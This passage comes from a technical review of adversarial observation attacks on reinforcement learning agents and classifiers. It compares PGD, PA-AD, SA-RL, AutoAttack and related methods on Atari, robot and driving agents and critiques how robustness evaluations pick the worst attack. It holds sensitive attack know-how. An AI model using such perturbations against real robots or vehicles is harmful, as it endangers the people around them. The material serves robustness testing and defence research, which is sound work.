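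Their disruptive attack maximises the squared distance between the policy's actions on the perturbed and clean images. The gradient of this loss is zero at the clean image if the policy always gives the same action for the same image, as with the loss that Zhang and colleagues used on simulated robots. Comparing plain FGSM with PGD under this loss would therefore measure almost only the effect of the starting point.

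Jin and colleagues also tried to steer the robot in a chosen direction. PGD still made the robot fail its tasks, but it steered poorly. With Diffusion Policy and π₀, the average movement shifted slightly away from the chosen direction on both tasks. Jin and colleagues attribute the trained network's better steering to its looser limit on image changes. An unsuitable step size could also have weakened PGD's steering, especially with raw gradients. A task success rate of zero would not reveal this, because almost any large error makes the robot fail.

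Computing the repeated gradients took 84 milliseconds per frame against ACT in the foam task, but 3.1 seconds against π₀ and 4.6 seconds against Diffusion Policy. In an informal test, nine students watched recordings of the attacks and pressed a key when something seemed wrong. They noticed PGD after 1.8 seconds on average, compared with 6.3 seconds for the fixed perturbation, because PGD visibly slowed the video.

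## Attacks that aim at the whole episode

Extra steps or a better step size can make PGD more likely to change the agent's action on a frame, but the attack still doesn't account for how much the new action will reduce the agent's later reward. An attack that accounts for the rest of the episode can do more harm with the same budget, sometimes with one gradient step per frame.

### Two decisions and a bridge

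Suppose an agent can either leave, which ends the episode with 4 points, or walk to a bridge. At the bridge, it can cross for 10 points or jump for 0. The agent normally walks to the bridge and crosses. An attacker can perturb the frame at each decision, with a budget large enough to make the agent choose either action.

PGD with the usual cross-entropy loss makes the agent's preferred action less likely. On the first frame, it fully achieves this objective by making the agent leave, but the agent still scores 4. If the attacker perturbs only the second frame, the agent jumps and scores 0.

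Aiming for the action with the lowest Q-value, as Multi-T does, also leaves 4 points. The Q-value of walking on is 10, because it assumes that the agent will act normally at the bridge, so leaving appears to be the worse action. To find the lowest possible total, the attacker has to count the later attacks too. For an agent that always takes its top action, in a game without randomness, that total is

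$$V(s) = \min_{a\,\in\,A_\varepsilon(s)}\big[\,r(s,a) + V(s')\,\big],$$

where A_ε(s) is the set of actions that some perturbation in the budget box can produce, r is the immediate reward and s′ is the next state. At the bridge V is 0, so at the start it is the smaller of 4 and 0.

The best plan depends on how vulnerable the agent will be later. If the attack at the bridge succeeds with probability p, the agent averages 10(1 − p) points there, and letting it walk on is the better plan only if p is above 0.6. The attacker can't work out p from the first frame, so they have to know the game and the agent's weaknesses already, or learn them by attacking many episodes.

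Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) prove in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* that four common per-frame objectives have this problem: making the best action less likely, making the worst action more likely, lowering the expected Q-value, and changing the action probabilities as much as possible. For each objective, they construct a small decision problem in which an attack that optimizes it perfectly on every frame can still do less damage than the most damaging attack.

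### Choosing an action instead of pixels

Finding the best attack on an episode is a reinforcement learning problem. The attacker observes the true state, chooses a perturbation and receives the agent's reward with its sign reversed. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* trained a network to choose the perturbations, and this attack is now known as SA-RL. The network has to output a change for every input value, or 28,224 numbers per frame for the usual Atari agent.

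Exploration makes this harder still. Training tries out perturbations and reinforces those that lower the agent's reward. The first attempts are close to random noise, which hardly affects an agent when the perturbation budget is small, so nearly every attempt earns the same reward and gives the network little information about what to change.

Sun and colleagues divide the work between two components in an attack called policy adversarial actor director (PA-AD). The director is a learned network that chooses how the agent's behaviour should change. The actor, which needs no training, computes the pixels from the agent's gradient. Against a DQN agent, the director picks a target action â, and the actor looks for the perturbation that gives it the largest lead:

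$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\Big[\pi(\hat a\mid x+\delta)-\max_{a\ne\hat a}\pi(a\mid x+\delta)\Big]$$

Here π is the softmax of the agent's Q-values. In the experiments on undefended agents, the actor takes a single FGSM step towards this goal. The agent then acts on the perturbed frame, and the director learns from the reward that follows.

In an Atari game, the director chooses among at most 18 actions instead of setting thousands of pixels. Even an untrained director disturbs the agent, because the actor is effective at pushing the agent towards whichever action the director names. If the actor can't make the agent take that action, the director still observes the reward from what the agent did and can learn to name a different action.

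Some agents, such as those trained with A2C, sample their actions from a probability distribution. For these agents, the director outputs one number per action, and the numbers sum to zero. With three actions, (1, −0.5, −0.5) means the actor should make the first action more likely and the other two less likely.

The approach suits undefended game-playing agents because they are easy to steer. Sun and colleagues ran 100-step PGD towards randomly chosen targets with a budget of 0.005. The attack succeeded every time on a DQN agent for Pong, but only 15% of the time on a CIFAR-10 classifier with a similar architecture. They suggest that DQN training is partly responsible because it does not push the values of different actions far apart.

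PA-AD provably produces the most damaging attack possible if its director is perfect and its actor solves its own problem exactly. A one-step actor doesn't solve it exactly, and the director's training may stall, so PA-AD can also miss that attack.

### PA-AD on undefended Atari agents

The table gives average rewards over 1,000 episodes. All the agents see images. The momentum attack takes ten gradient steps on the usual loss and is the closest attack here to PGD. The Q-value attack also takes ten steps, but it does not apply to A2C agents because they have no Q-values.

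| Agent and game | Budget ε | No attack | FGSM | Momentum | Lowest Q-value | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | −10 | −14 | 14 | 20 | −21 |
| DQN, Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 53 | 52 | 88 | 94 | 19 |
| DQN, RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 17,012 | 15,823 | 5,765 | 43,615 | 0 |
| DQN, Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 | 12 | 12 | 15 | 34 | 9 |
| DQN, Seaquest | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 3,820 | 2,337 | 6,468 | 8,152 | 2,304 |
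| DQN, Alien | 0.00075 | 1,623 | 819 | 775 | 938 | 1,693 | 256 |
| A2C, Pong | 0.0005 | 20 | −4 | −11 | – | 20 | −13 |
| A2C, Breakout | 0.0005 | 356 | 86 | 74 | – | 353 | 44 |
| A2C, RoadRunner | 0.002 | 34,367 | 9,198 | 5,410 | – | 36,550 | 2,773 |

These budgets are tiny, a twentieth of a grey level for DQN on Pong. They avoid much of the floor effect because FGSM leaves most of these agents with a good part of their reward.

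PA-AD gave the lowest reward in all 13 combinations of agent and game that Sun and colleagues tested, although its margin on Seaquest with DQN is within the noise. Ten steps with momentum did little more damage than FGSM in most of the DQN games, while PA-AD often did much more damage with one step. On these agents, what the attack pushed the policy towards mattered more than the number of gradient steps.

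The experiment does not show how much of the gain comes from planning. In some games, pushing the agent towards the same action on every frame might do nearly as well. A tester could check this without training anything by running targeted FGSM once for each possible action and keeping the lowest reward.

SA-RL had almost no effect in most games. On Pong, the DQN agent scored 20 under SA-RL and 21 under random noise with the same budget. Both learned attackers trained for the same number of frames, 5 million against DQN agents and 10 million against A2C agents. More training might have helped SA-RL. Still, a tester who tried only this attack would have concluded that fragile agents were robust.

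Unlike FGSM, PA-AD has to be trained before it can be used. Tekgul and Marchal measured 1.3 milliseconds for FGSM on a DQN agent. At that speed, computing the gradients for 5 million frames would take about 1.8 hours, and playing the game and updating the director would take additional time. Once trained, PA-AD needs one gradient per frame, like FGSM, plus a pass through the director.

### The same 30 steps with a better target

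Robustly trained agents were much harder to steer, so Sun and colleagues gave every attack 30 PGD steps of ε/10. They tested the SA-DQN agents of Zhang and colleagues and the RADIAL agents of Oikarinen and colleagues, which included some trained with A3C. These are averages over 50 episodes:

| Agent, game and budget | No attack | Usual loss | Lowest Q-value | Largest policy change | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
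| RADIAL-DQN, RoadRunner, 3/255 | 39,102 | 9,808 | 39,866 | 18,994 | 1,366 |
| RADIAL-DQN, BankHeist, 3/255 | 1,060 | 801 | 842 | 1,023 | 397 |
| RADIAL-A3C, RoadRunner, 3/255 | 30,854 | 30,198 | 29,988 | 31,170 | 29,768 |
| SA-DQN, RoadRunner, 1/255 | 46,440 | 40,422 | 42,790 | 45,946 | 38,652 |
| SA-DQN, BankHeist, 1/255 | 1,237 | 1,235 | 1,237 | 1,236 | 1,237 |

The attacks in the first row used the same budget, number of steps and step size. Ordinary PGD left the agent with a quarter of its reward and PA-AD left it with 3%, so the difference comes from PA-AD's better choice of targets. PA-AD's advantage was less clear on BankHeist, where PGD with momentum left the agent with 460 points, close to the 397 under PA-AD.

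The Q-value attack did not lower the RADIAL-DQN agent's reward on RoadRunner, although random noise of the same budget cut it to 23,766. Perhaps the attack kept pushing towards an action it could not induce within the budget, and so left the agent's choice unchanged. PGD with the usual loss succeeds if the agent switches to any other action, and PA-AD can learn which actions it can induce within the budget.

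No attack harmed the SA-DQN agent on BankHeist. This is good evidence of robustness because Zhang and colleagues had also proved that, for over 98% of the agent's actions, no perturbation of one grey level could change the action.

Training against a per-frame attack with the usual loss gave only partial protection from PA-AD. An A2C agent trained this way on BankHeist scored 948 points without an attack, 813 under a per-frame attack with that loss at 3/255, and 521 under PA-AD.

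### Changing the loss inside PGD

A tester can also change PGD's objective without training a new attacker. Lowering the Q-value of the chosen action is meant to increase the damage, but it worked poorly on the undefended Atari agents. With DQN, the Q-value attack did more damage than FGSM on only one of the seven games tested, RoadRunner.

It did better in some experiments without images. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) reports attacks on agents that control Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, from 111 numerical readings. The agents learned with SAC, and the robust ones also used a training method called VALT. Two of them learned Q-values that allow for an adversary during later steps, and one did not. For SA-RL and PA-AD, the table gives the lower reward from two versions of each attack, trained with different algorithms. The remaining attack, Robust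 Sarsa, first learns a new Q-function for the agent and then uses gradients to lower its value.

| Agent | No attack | PGD on Q-value | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 6,583 | −23 | −106 | −1,953 | −1,047 |
| VALT-EPS, Q-values allow for attack | 6,332 | 1,487 | 3,356 | 1,738 | 4,585 |
| VALT-SOFT, Q-values allow for attack | 6,719 | 2,757 | 3,088 | 3,808 | 3,684 |
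| VALT-EPS, ordinary Q-values | 6,204 | 3,462 | 1,538 | 1,155 | 2,332 |

PGD on the Q-value gave the lowest reward on both agents whose Q-values account for later attacks, and on no others. The bridge example may explain why. Ordinary Q-values misled the attacker there because they were based on normal behaviour at the bridge. If the Q-values already include the effect of later attacks, minimising them on each frame comes closer to minimising the episode's reward. This explanation is tentative because each result averages only 20 episodes and the leads over the next-best attack are within the noise.

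PGD can also target the agent's whole action distribution. *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective* does this for policies that choose their actions at random from a continuous range. Its ordinary PGD compares one sampled action on the clean observation with one on the perturbed observation, so chance affects every gradient. Distribution-aware PGD (DAPGD) instead maximises the Bhattacharyya distance, which measures how little two distributions overlap:

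$$D_B = -\ln\int\sqrt{\pi(a\mid s+\delta)\,\pi(a\mid s)}\;da$$

The distance is zero when δ is zero, so the attack starts from a slightly randomised observation to get a usable gradient.

The experiments used simulated cars with lidar and motion sensors, not images. With a budget of 0.1 and 100 steps of 2/255, the agents earned these average rewards:

| Task | No attack | PGD | TPGD | DAPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
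| Goal | 26.0 | 23.0 | 20.7 | 20.0 |
| Circle | 42.1 | 40.9 | 33.8 | 33.5 |
| Button | 9.1 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 5.4 |

TPGD is an older variant that maximises another measure of difference between distributions, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. On Goal and Circle, it achieved most of DAPGD's improvement over PGD. For a single action drawn from a normal distribution whose mean moves from μ to μ′ while its spread σ stays fixed,

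$$D_B = \frac{(\mu'-\mu)^2}{8\sigma^2}, \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{(\mu'-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

One distance is always a quarter of the other, so their gradients have the same signs, and a gradient-sign attack takes the same steps with either. If the spread of these policies does not depend on the observation, the gain comes from comparing whole distributions, and the choice of distance matters little. DAPGD still ignores what happens after the current action. In the bridge example, it would make the agent leave and score 4.

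### When the learned attacker is the weak part

A learned attacker can fail because the agent is robust or because the attacker was poorly trained. On Walker, a simulated walking robot with 17 readings, Sun and colleagues trained SA-RL and PA-AD attackers with 216 combinations of settings each. The undefended agent earned 4,472 points without an attack. Only one SA-RL attacker reduced its reward to below 2,000, and most left it between 4,000 and 4,500. About a fifth of the PA-AD attackers reduced it to below 2,000. PA-AD was easier to train, but most of its settings gave a much weaker attack than the best ones.

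Settings that work on one agent may also fail on another. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, tried 432 PA-AD configurations on agents trained with six defences. The strongest 5% of configurations against each defence, about 22, overlapped little with the strongest against the others. Reusing the settings that broke an earlier defence can therefore make a new one look more robust than it is.

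Their experiments used simulated robots, and a thorough search took a lot of computation even with low-dimensional readings. Each agent faced 2,328 learned attackers, and evaluating six methods took about 8,300 processor-hours per task. In a test of random search with Robust Sarsa, samples of 7 to 56 configurations never beat the full search, though the larger samples came close.

A large search with one kind of learned attack can miss a serious weakness. The PA-ATLA defence trains an agent in alternation with a PA-AD attacker. On the Walker task, this agent earned 5,781 points without an attack and 3,736 under the strongest of 1,296 PA-AD attackers. Robust Sarsa, with only 432 attackers, cut its reward to 1,624. The agent had probably adapted to the kind of attack it faced in training, as agents trained on one-step attacks do.

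### Evaluations of Atari agents in 2025 and 2026

Recent evaluations of robust image-based agents do not always include both PGD and a learned attacker. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) tests its Atari agents with FGSM and 10-step PGD, and calculates how many of their actions provably cannot change. It uses the learned attackers SA-RL and PA-AD only on agents that control simulated robots.

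This omission could matter. On RoadRunner with a budget of 3/255, the score of the paper's RADIAL-DQN agent fell from 46,224 to 42,162 under PGD. In Sun and colleagues' test with the same game and budget, PA-AD reduced a RADIAL-DQN agent's score from 39,102 to 1,366. The gap is not all due to PA-AD, because the clean scores suggest these may be different versions of the agent and the PGD runs differed in length. But the 10-step result alone can't rule out a similar collapse.

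In 2026, He et al. used a learned attacker on images, but without PGD. They attacked Pong agents protected by two defences, MF and MimicDiffusion, using FGSM, PA-AD, EDGE and several other methods. Under PA-AD and EDGE, the agents scored at most 11.27 with MF and 13 to 14 with MimicDiffusion. Their own attack, AAT, which is trained on recorded play, did more damage and reduced the score of the DQN agent with MF to 2.97.

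Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, count PGD and PA-AD among the state-of-the-art attacks on image-based agents. They note that newer defences withstand both by reconstructing the true image with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise. Their attack, SHIFT, uses a diffusion model to generate a believable but false frame, such as a street without the pedestrian who is crossing it. It steers the image so that the agent chooses an action with a low Q-value in the true state. SHIFT cut rewards by more than half in various environments, even against these defences. It does not keep each pixel within a budget ε, so its success does not contradict the agents' scores under PGD and PA-AD, which cover only perturbations within that budget.

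## Taking the worst result over several attacks

No single attack did the most damage to every agent in the experiments so far. An evaluator can therefore run several attacks and report the worst result, as researchers who test image classifiers routinely do. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined four attacks into a fixed test called AutoAttack, which counts an image as broken if any of the four makes the network misclassify it. Policies need more care because they play episodes instead of labelling separate images. The evaluator has to decide where to take the worst case, and the lowest of several scores may be too low by chance.

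### Four attacks on each image

AutoAttack runs these attacks with the same settings on every network:

- Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size, takes 100 steps to raise the cross-entropy loss.
- Auto-PGD takes 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes, using a different loss called the difference of logits ratio (DLR).
- The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the class, with 100 steps for each of nine wrong classes.
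- Square Attack makes up to 5,000 random changes and keeps those that help.

Square Attack needs only the network's output scores, not its gradients, so it can succeed where gradients are zero or misleading. The table gives robust accuracy for five of the networks that Croce and Hein tested. The last three are published CIFAR-10 defences, labelled A to C.

| Network | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Originally reported |
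|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% | 89.62% |
| Defence A | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% | 66.9% |
| Defence B | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% | 43.17% |
| Defence C | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

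On defence C, Square Attack lowered accuracy much more than any of the gradient attacks, and FAB did not lower it at all. On defence A, the four attacks together lowered accuracy by two points more than the best single attack, because different attacks succeeded on different images.

Defence B shows why AutoAttack uses two losses. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks as the network becomes more certain of its answer. If the probability of the correct class rounds to exactly 1, the computed gradient is exactly zero. A network can reach this point just by multiplying all its scores by a large number, which doesn't change any of its decisions. The DLR loss avoids the problem by dividing one difference between scores by another:

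$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Here z_y is the score of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest scores. Multiplying every score by 1,000 leaves the ratio unchanged. Croce and Hein confirmed the cause by dividing defence B's scores by a constant, after which ordinary PGD became much more effective.

DQN agents could have the same problem, because attackers usually pass the Q-values through a softmax. If the best action's Q-value is 200 higher than the others, the softmax gives the others a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The targeted version of DLR uses the fourth-largest score, so it doesn't work on an agent with only three actions.

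AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of 49 networks without a random component. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them and more than 30 for eight. For the remaining network, AutoAttack's result was within 0.03 points of the result from PGD with 200 steps and 180 restarts, which takes much more computation.

AutoAttack is still widely used. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, grew out of AutoAttack's leaderboard and replaced it. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls AutoAttack RobustBench's standard tool, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses it on 1,024 images per network. But *Auto-ART* (2026) cites an attack that outperformed it on 16 of 20 defences, and Croce and Hein themselves recommend AutoAttack only as a minimum test for any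 new defence. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) reports that flawed methods still make many robustness evaluations unreliable, and presents a benchmark for comparing implementations of gradient attacks.

### A step size that adjusts itself

Auto-PGD starts with steps of 2ε, which can cross the whole budget box, and shortens them when progress stalls. In a 100-step run, it checks its progress after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 steps. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since the last check and the step size did not change at that check. After each halving, it continues from the best image so far. If it halves the step size at every check, the final step size is ε/128.

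The long early steps explore the box, and the short later ones refine the result. In the two-pixel example, PGD with a fixed step of 0.5 kept jumping over the harmful range. Halving the step whenever progress stalled would have let it reach that range.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD, which combined three fixed step sizes (ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε) with and without momentum. With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 of 43 networks. Most of the other 11 had obfuscated gradients, and fixed steps of 2ε worked best on them. On average, Auto-PGD left 54.00% accuracy, slightly less than the 54.84% left by the best fixed setting, ε/4 with momentum. Doldo and colleagues also found little difference between Auto-PGD and a well-chosen fixed step. The main benefit of Auto-PGD is that the tester can't choose a bad step size, which was a problem in the published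 patch attack on robot arms.

Auto-PGD could attack an Atari agent's frames in the same way, with the agent's preferred action in place of the correct label. Running all of AutoAttack would be slow. An agent with six actions has five wrong ones to target, so the three gradient attacks take 1,100 steps per frame. If each step took the 1.3 milliseconds that Tekgul and Marchal measured for one FGSM perturbation, a 1,250-frame episode would take about half an hour, not counting Square Attack's queries. A tester could do this for a few episodes but would probably use a smaller set of attacks for most episodes.

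### Worst frame, worst episode or worst row

Papers often list the error rate under each attack and use the highest as the overall result. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, explains why this can badly understate a classifier's weakness. Suppose each of n attacks fools the network on exactly one of n images, and that image is different for each attack. Each attack then has an error rate of 1/n, but an attacker who chooses the right attack for each image always succeeds. Goodfellow recommends taking the worst result for each image and then averaging over the images, which he calls attack bundling. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, gives the same advice.

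The equivalent for a policy is to choose the worst attack for each episode. Suppose attack A makes a robot fail in episodes 1 to 5, and attack B in episodes 6 to 10:

| Episodes | Under attack A | Under attack B | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Fails | Succeeds | Fails |
| 6 to 10 | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| Success rate | 50% | 50% | 0% |

The lowest success rate in a results table with one row per attack would be 50%, but there is no episode in which the robot withstands both attacks. If R(e, a) is the reward in episode e under attack a, the two calculations always satisfy

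$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{e}\min_a R(e,a)\ \le\ \min_a \frac{1}{n}\sum_{e} R(e,a).$$

The left side uses the worst attack for each episode, and the right side uses the worst row of the table. Wu and Vorobeychik list four average rewards for each Atari agent. Taking the lowest of the four corresponds to the right side, so choosing the worst attack for each episode could have given lower scores.

An evaluator can also combine attacks within an episode by computing several perturbations for each frame and showing the agent the one that seems most harmful. Wu and Vorobeychik's Multi attack does this with up to 1,000 random starts. Combining attacks this way can produce episodes that no single attack would. For example, a robot might recover from one wrong movement but not from two. If attack A can cause only the first and attack B only the second, the robot survives each attack alone but fails under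 the combined attack.

Combining attacks on each frame can also make them weaker. The agent in the earlier example can leave for 4 points or walk to a bridge, where it can cross for 10 points or jump for 0. Suppose attack A can make the agent leave, while attack B works only at the bridge, where it makes the agent jump. The agent scores 4 under A alone and 0 under B alone. An attacker who uses the first perturbation that changes the action will use A on the first frame, so the agent never reaches the bridge and scores 4. Choosing well on each frame depends on accurately estimating the harm each perturbation will do. A learned attacker such as PA-AD has a better basis for this choice, and a tester can also add it to the table as another attack.

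The calculations describe attackers with different abilities. For a table-level minimum, the attacker chooses one attack and uses it in every episode. An attacker who chooses an attack for each episode has to know in advance how that episode will go, which is easy in a simulator that can replay it but usually impossible against a running robot. Combining attacks on each frame requires enough time to compute them all before the agent acts. Goodfellow makes the same point about attackers who have little time or do not know the clean image beforehand.

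### Five restarts on a path-finding team

*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (Ahmed, 2026) shows how these choices affect how much restarts seem to help. Ahmed trained four agents to reach their goals on an 8 × 8 grid without blocking each other. Each agent sees a 5 × 5 window around itself as three maps that mark obstacles, other agents and the direction of its goal. The input is therefore 75 numbers, each 0 or 1, rather than a camera or screen image.

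The perturbed values must also stay between 0 and 1, so the attacker can only lower a 1 or raise a 0. This cuts the range for each value from 2ε to ε. PGD takes ten steps of 2ε/10 from a random point, for a total of 2ε, twice the width of that range.

Ahmed's main tests used one random start. As a check, he ran PGD with five random starts, 30 episodes each, and reported the lowest of the five success rates (the share of agents that reach their goals in time).

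| Policy | ε = 0.20, lowest of five | ε = 0.30, lowest of five |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 72.5% | 42.5% |
| Trained on attacked inputs | 79.2% | 68.3% |
| Same, then trained for more stable actions under random noise | 82.5% | 75.8% |

These rates were 3 to 8 percentage points lower than with one start, and the policies ranked in the same order. Ahmed concludes that a weak search for perturbations did not cause the differences between the policies.

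The test gives little evidence about the value of restarts, because it takes the minimum over whole sets of episodes. The third random start comes from the same distribution as the first, so on new maps it would do the same damage on average, even if it happened to do the most damage on these 30. An attacker gains from restarts by keeping the best one on each frame or in each episode. Ahmed could have measured the per-episode gain without running more episodes, by taking the lowest result for each map.

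The check also conflicts with another result in the paper. The introduction reports that one gradient-sign step at ε = 0.20 lowered the undefended policy's success to 2.5%, but PGD at the same budget left it at 72.5% even with five starts. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* treats a one-step attack that beats a many-step one as a sign that the many-step attack is faulty. If both figures are correct, PGD missed most of the damage that one step could do. The 2.5% may instead belong to a different setting, since Ahmed tested 21 combinations of attack and strength and elsewhere describes 2.5% as the worst result among them.

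### Low scores by chance

Even without an attack, a policy's score varies from one set of episodes to the next, and the lowest of several scores is usually below the true average. Suppose a policy succeeds in 90% of episodes under each of five equally strong attacks. In a set of 30 independent episodes, its success rate has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times 0.1}{30}}\approx 5.5\text{ percentage points}.$$

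For scores that follow a normal distribution, the lowest of five is on average 1.16σ below the mean. The lowest success rate would therefore be about 6 points too low, or 84% instead of 90%, although no attack is stronger than the others. The effect grows with the number of attacks and shrinks with the number of episodes:

| Equally strong attacks | Expected shortfall, 30 episodes each | Expected shortfall, 300 episodes each |
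|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.1 points | 1.0 point |
| 5 | 6.4 points | 2.0 points |
| 10 | 8.4 points | 2.7 points |
| 21 | 10.3 points | 3.3 points |

If one attack is much stronger than the rest, it nearly always gives the lowest score, and the bias almost disappears. The bias therefore can't explain Ahmed's figure of 2.5% for the undefended policy. It matters more when a defence leaves all the attacks about equally weak, and it then makes the defence look worse than it is. A weak attack makes a defence look better than it is, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

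For Ahmed's restart test, the 6-point figure is probably too high. Each episode has four agents, and if they succeeded or failed independently, 30 episodes would provide 120 results and the bias would halve to 3 points. But one blocked agent can hold up the others, so the true figure lies somewhere between 3 and 6 points. However, scores closer to 50% vary more, which would increase the bias.

More importantly, the five runs used the same pool of seeds, the numbers that fix each episode's map and starting positions. A hard map lowers all five scores together, so it doesn't make one of them stand out. If the scores have a correlation of ρ, the expected shortfall becomes

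$$1.16\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}.$$

With ρ = 0.75, the drop expected from chance would be about 3 points instead of 6. Ahmed does not report the correlation, but chance alone could plausibly explain much of the 3- to 8-point drop.

Using the same seeds for every attack is therefore a good first remedy, and it also lets the tester compare attacks episode by episode. But it can't remove the variation from random starts or from a policy that picks its actions at random.

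A more complete remedy is to choose the attack on one set of episodes and report its score on another. A tester might run five attacks on 30 episodes each, choose the one that gives the policy its lowest success rate, and run only that attack on 200 new episodes. The chosen attack may not be quite the strongest, but the choice doesn't bias its final score downward. At a true success rate of 90%, that score has a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points.

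Choosing the worst attack for each episode can create a larger bias if the results are random. Suppose a policy succeeds in 80% of attempts at every episode under either of two attacks. If the tester runs each attack once and keeps the worse result, the policy succeeds only when it survives both, which happens 64% of the time. Averaging five runs of each attack before choosing raises the expected result to 70%, still below 80%. For classifiers with a random component, Croce and Hein chose the stronger attack on each image by its average over five runs. To remove the bias, the tester has to rerun the chosen attack with new random numbers.

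None of this applies if the game, agent and attack repeat exactly when the tester replays an episode, because the lowest result is then real for that episode. Combining attacks on each frame also avoids the problem, because the combination is one attack with one average score.

### Evaluations that used FGSM alone

Some papers test only one attack, so they have no results to combine. *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach* (Mohan, Rößle and colleagues, 2025) tests a defence for simulated driving against FGSM alone. The "ensemble" is the defence, which passes each observation through three filters and averages their outputs. One filter adds random noise. The other two reconstruct the observation, one with a small neural network and the other with principal component analysis, which keeps only the main patterns in the data. The agent observes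 25 numbers rather than an image.

| Scenario | Reward: no attack | Reward: FGSM | Reward: FGSM with defence | Collision rate: no attack | Collision rate: FGSM | Collision rate: FGSM with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 30.63 | 5.87 | 18.38 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Merge | 11.93 | 2.90 | 11.49 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.02 |

The defence recovered half of the lost reward on the highway and 95% when merging. These are large improvements against this attack, but it computes its gradient on the agent without the filters. An attacker who knew about the filters could compute the gradient through all three, averaging over several draws of the random noise, and might do much more damage.

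The filters' design also suggests a limit to their protection. One of the three filters adds noise, which leaves the original perturbation in place, so even if the other two removed it completely, a third of it would remain in the average. The defence would then have much the same effect as dividing the attacker's budget by three. FGSM at a third of the budget on the undefended agent would be a useful comparison. The paper lists PGD as future work, and the later *RoAd-RL* benchmark includes it.

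In *Network Randomization*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019) ran a similar test on agents that do see images. They mainly aimed to help agents cope with unfamiliar colours and textures by passing each frame through a layer with random weights, but they also attacked the agents using FGSM with ε = 0.01. The scores below are success rates in CoinRun and total rewards in DeepMind Lab, a three-dimensional maze game.

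| Task | Ordinary PPO: clean / FGSM | With random layer: clean / FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, small version | 100 / 61.5 | 100 / 88.0 |
| CoinRun, large version | 96.2 / 77.4 | 99.6 / 84.4 |
| DeepMind Lab | 352.5 / 163.5 | 368.0 / 184.0 |

The random layer helped most in the small version of CoinRun. In the other two tasks, both agents lost similar shares of their reward. If the attack used different random weights from those the agent acted with, that mismatch could explain part of the apparent resistance. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends averaging over the randomness and checking that the attack succeeds when the random weights are fixed.

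The DeepMind Lab agent with the random layer lost half its reward, so it is not robust at that budget. The 88% success rate in the small version of CoinRun is less conclusive, because a stronger attack within the same budget could lower it much further.

FGSM alone also cannot show which of two defences is better, since the order may change under another attack. On RoadRunner at 15/255, Wu and Vorobeychik's agent trained on attacked frames did much better than their agent trained on interval bounds under an attack with a single random start, but much worse under PGD. The two agents' lowest scores over all four attacks were nearly equal, at 4,845 and 4,505 points.
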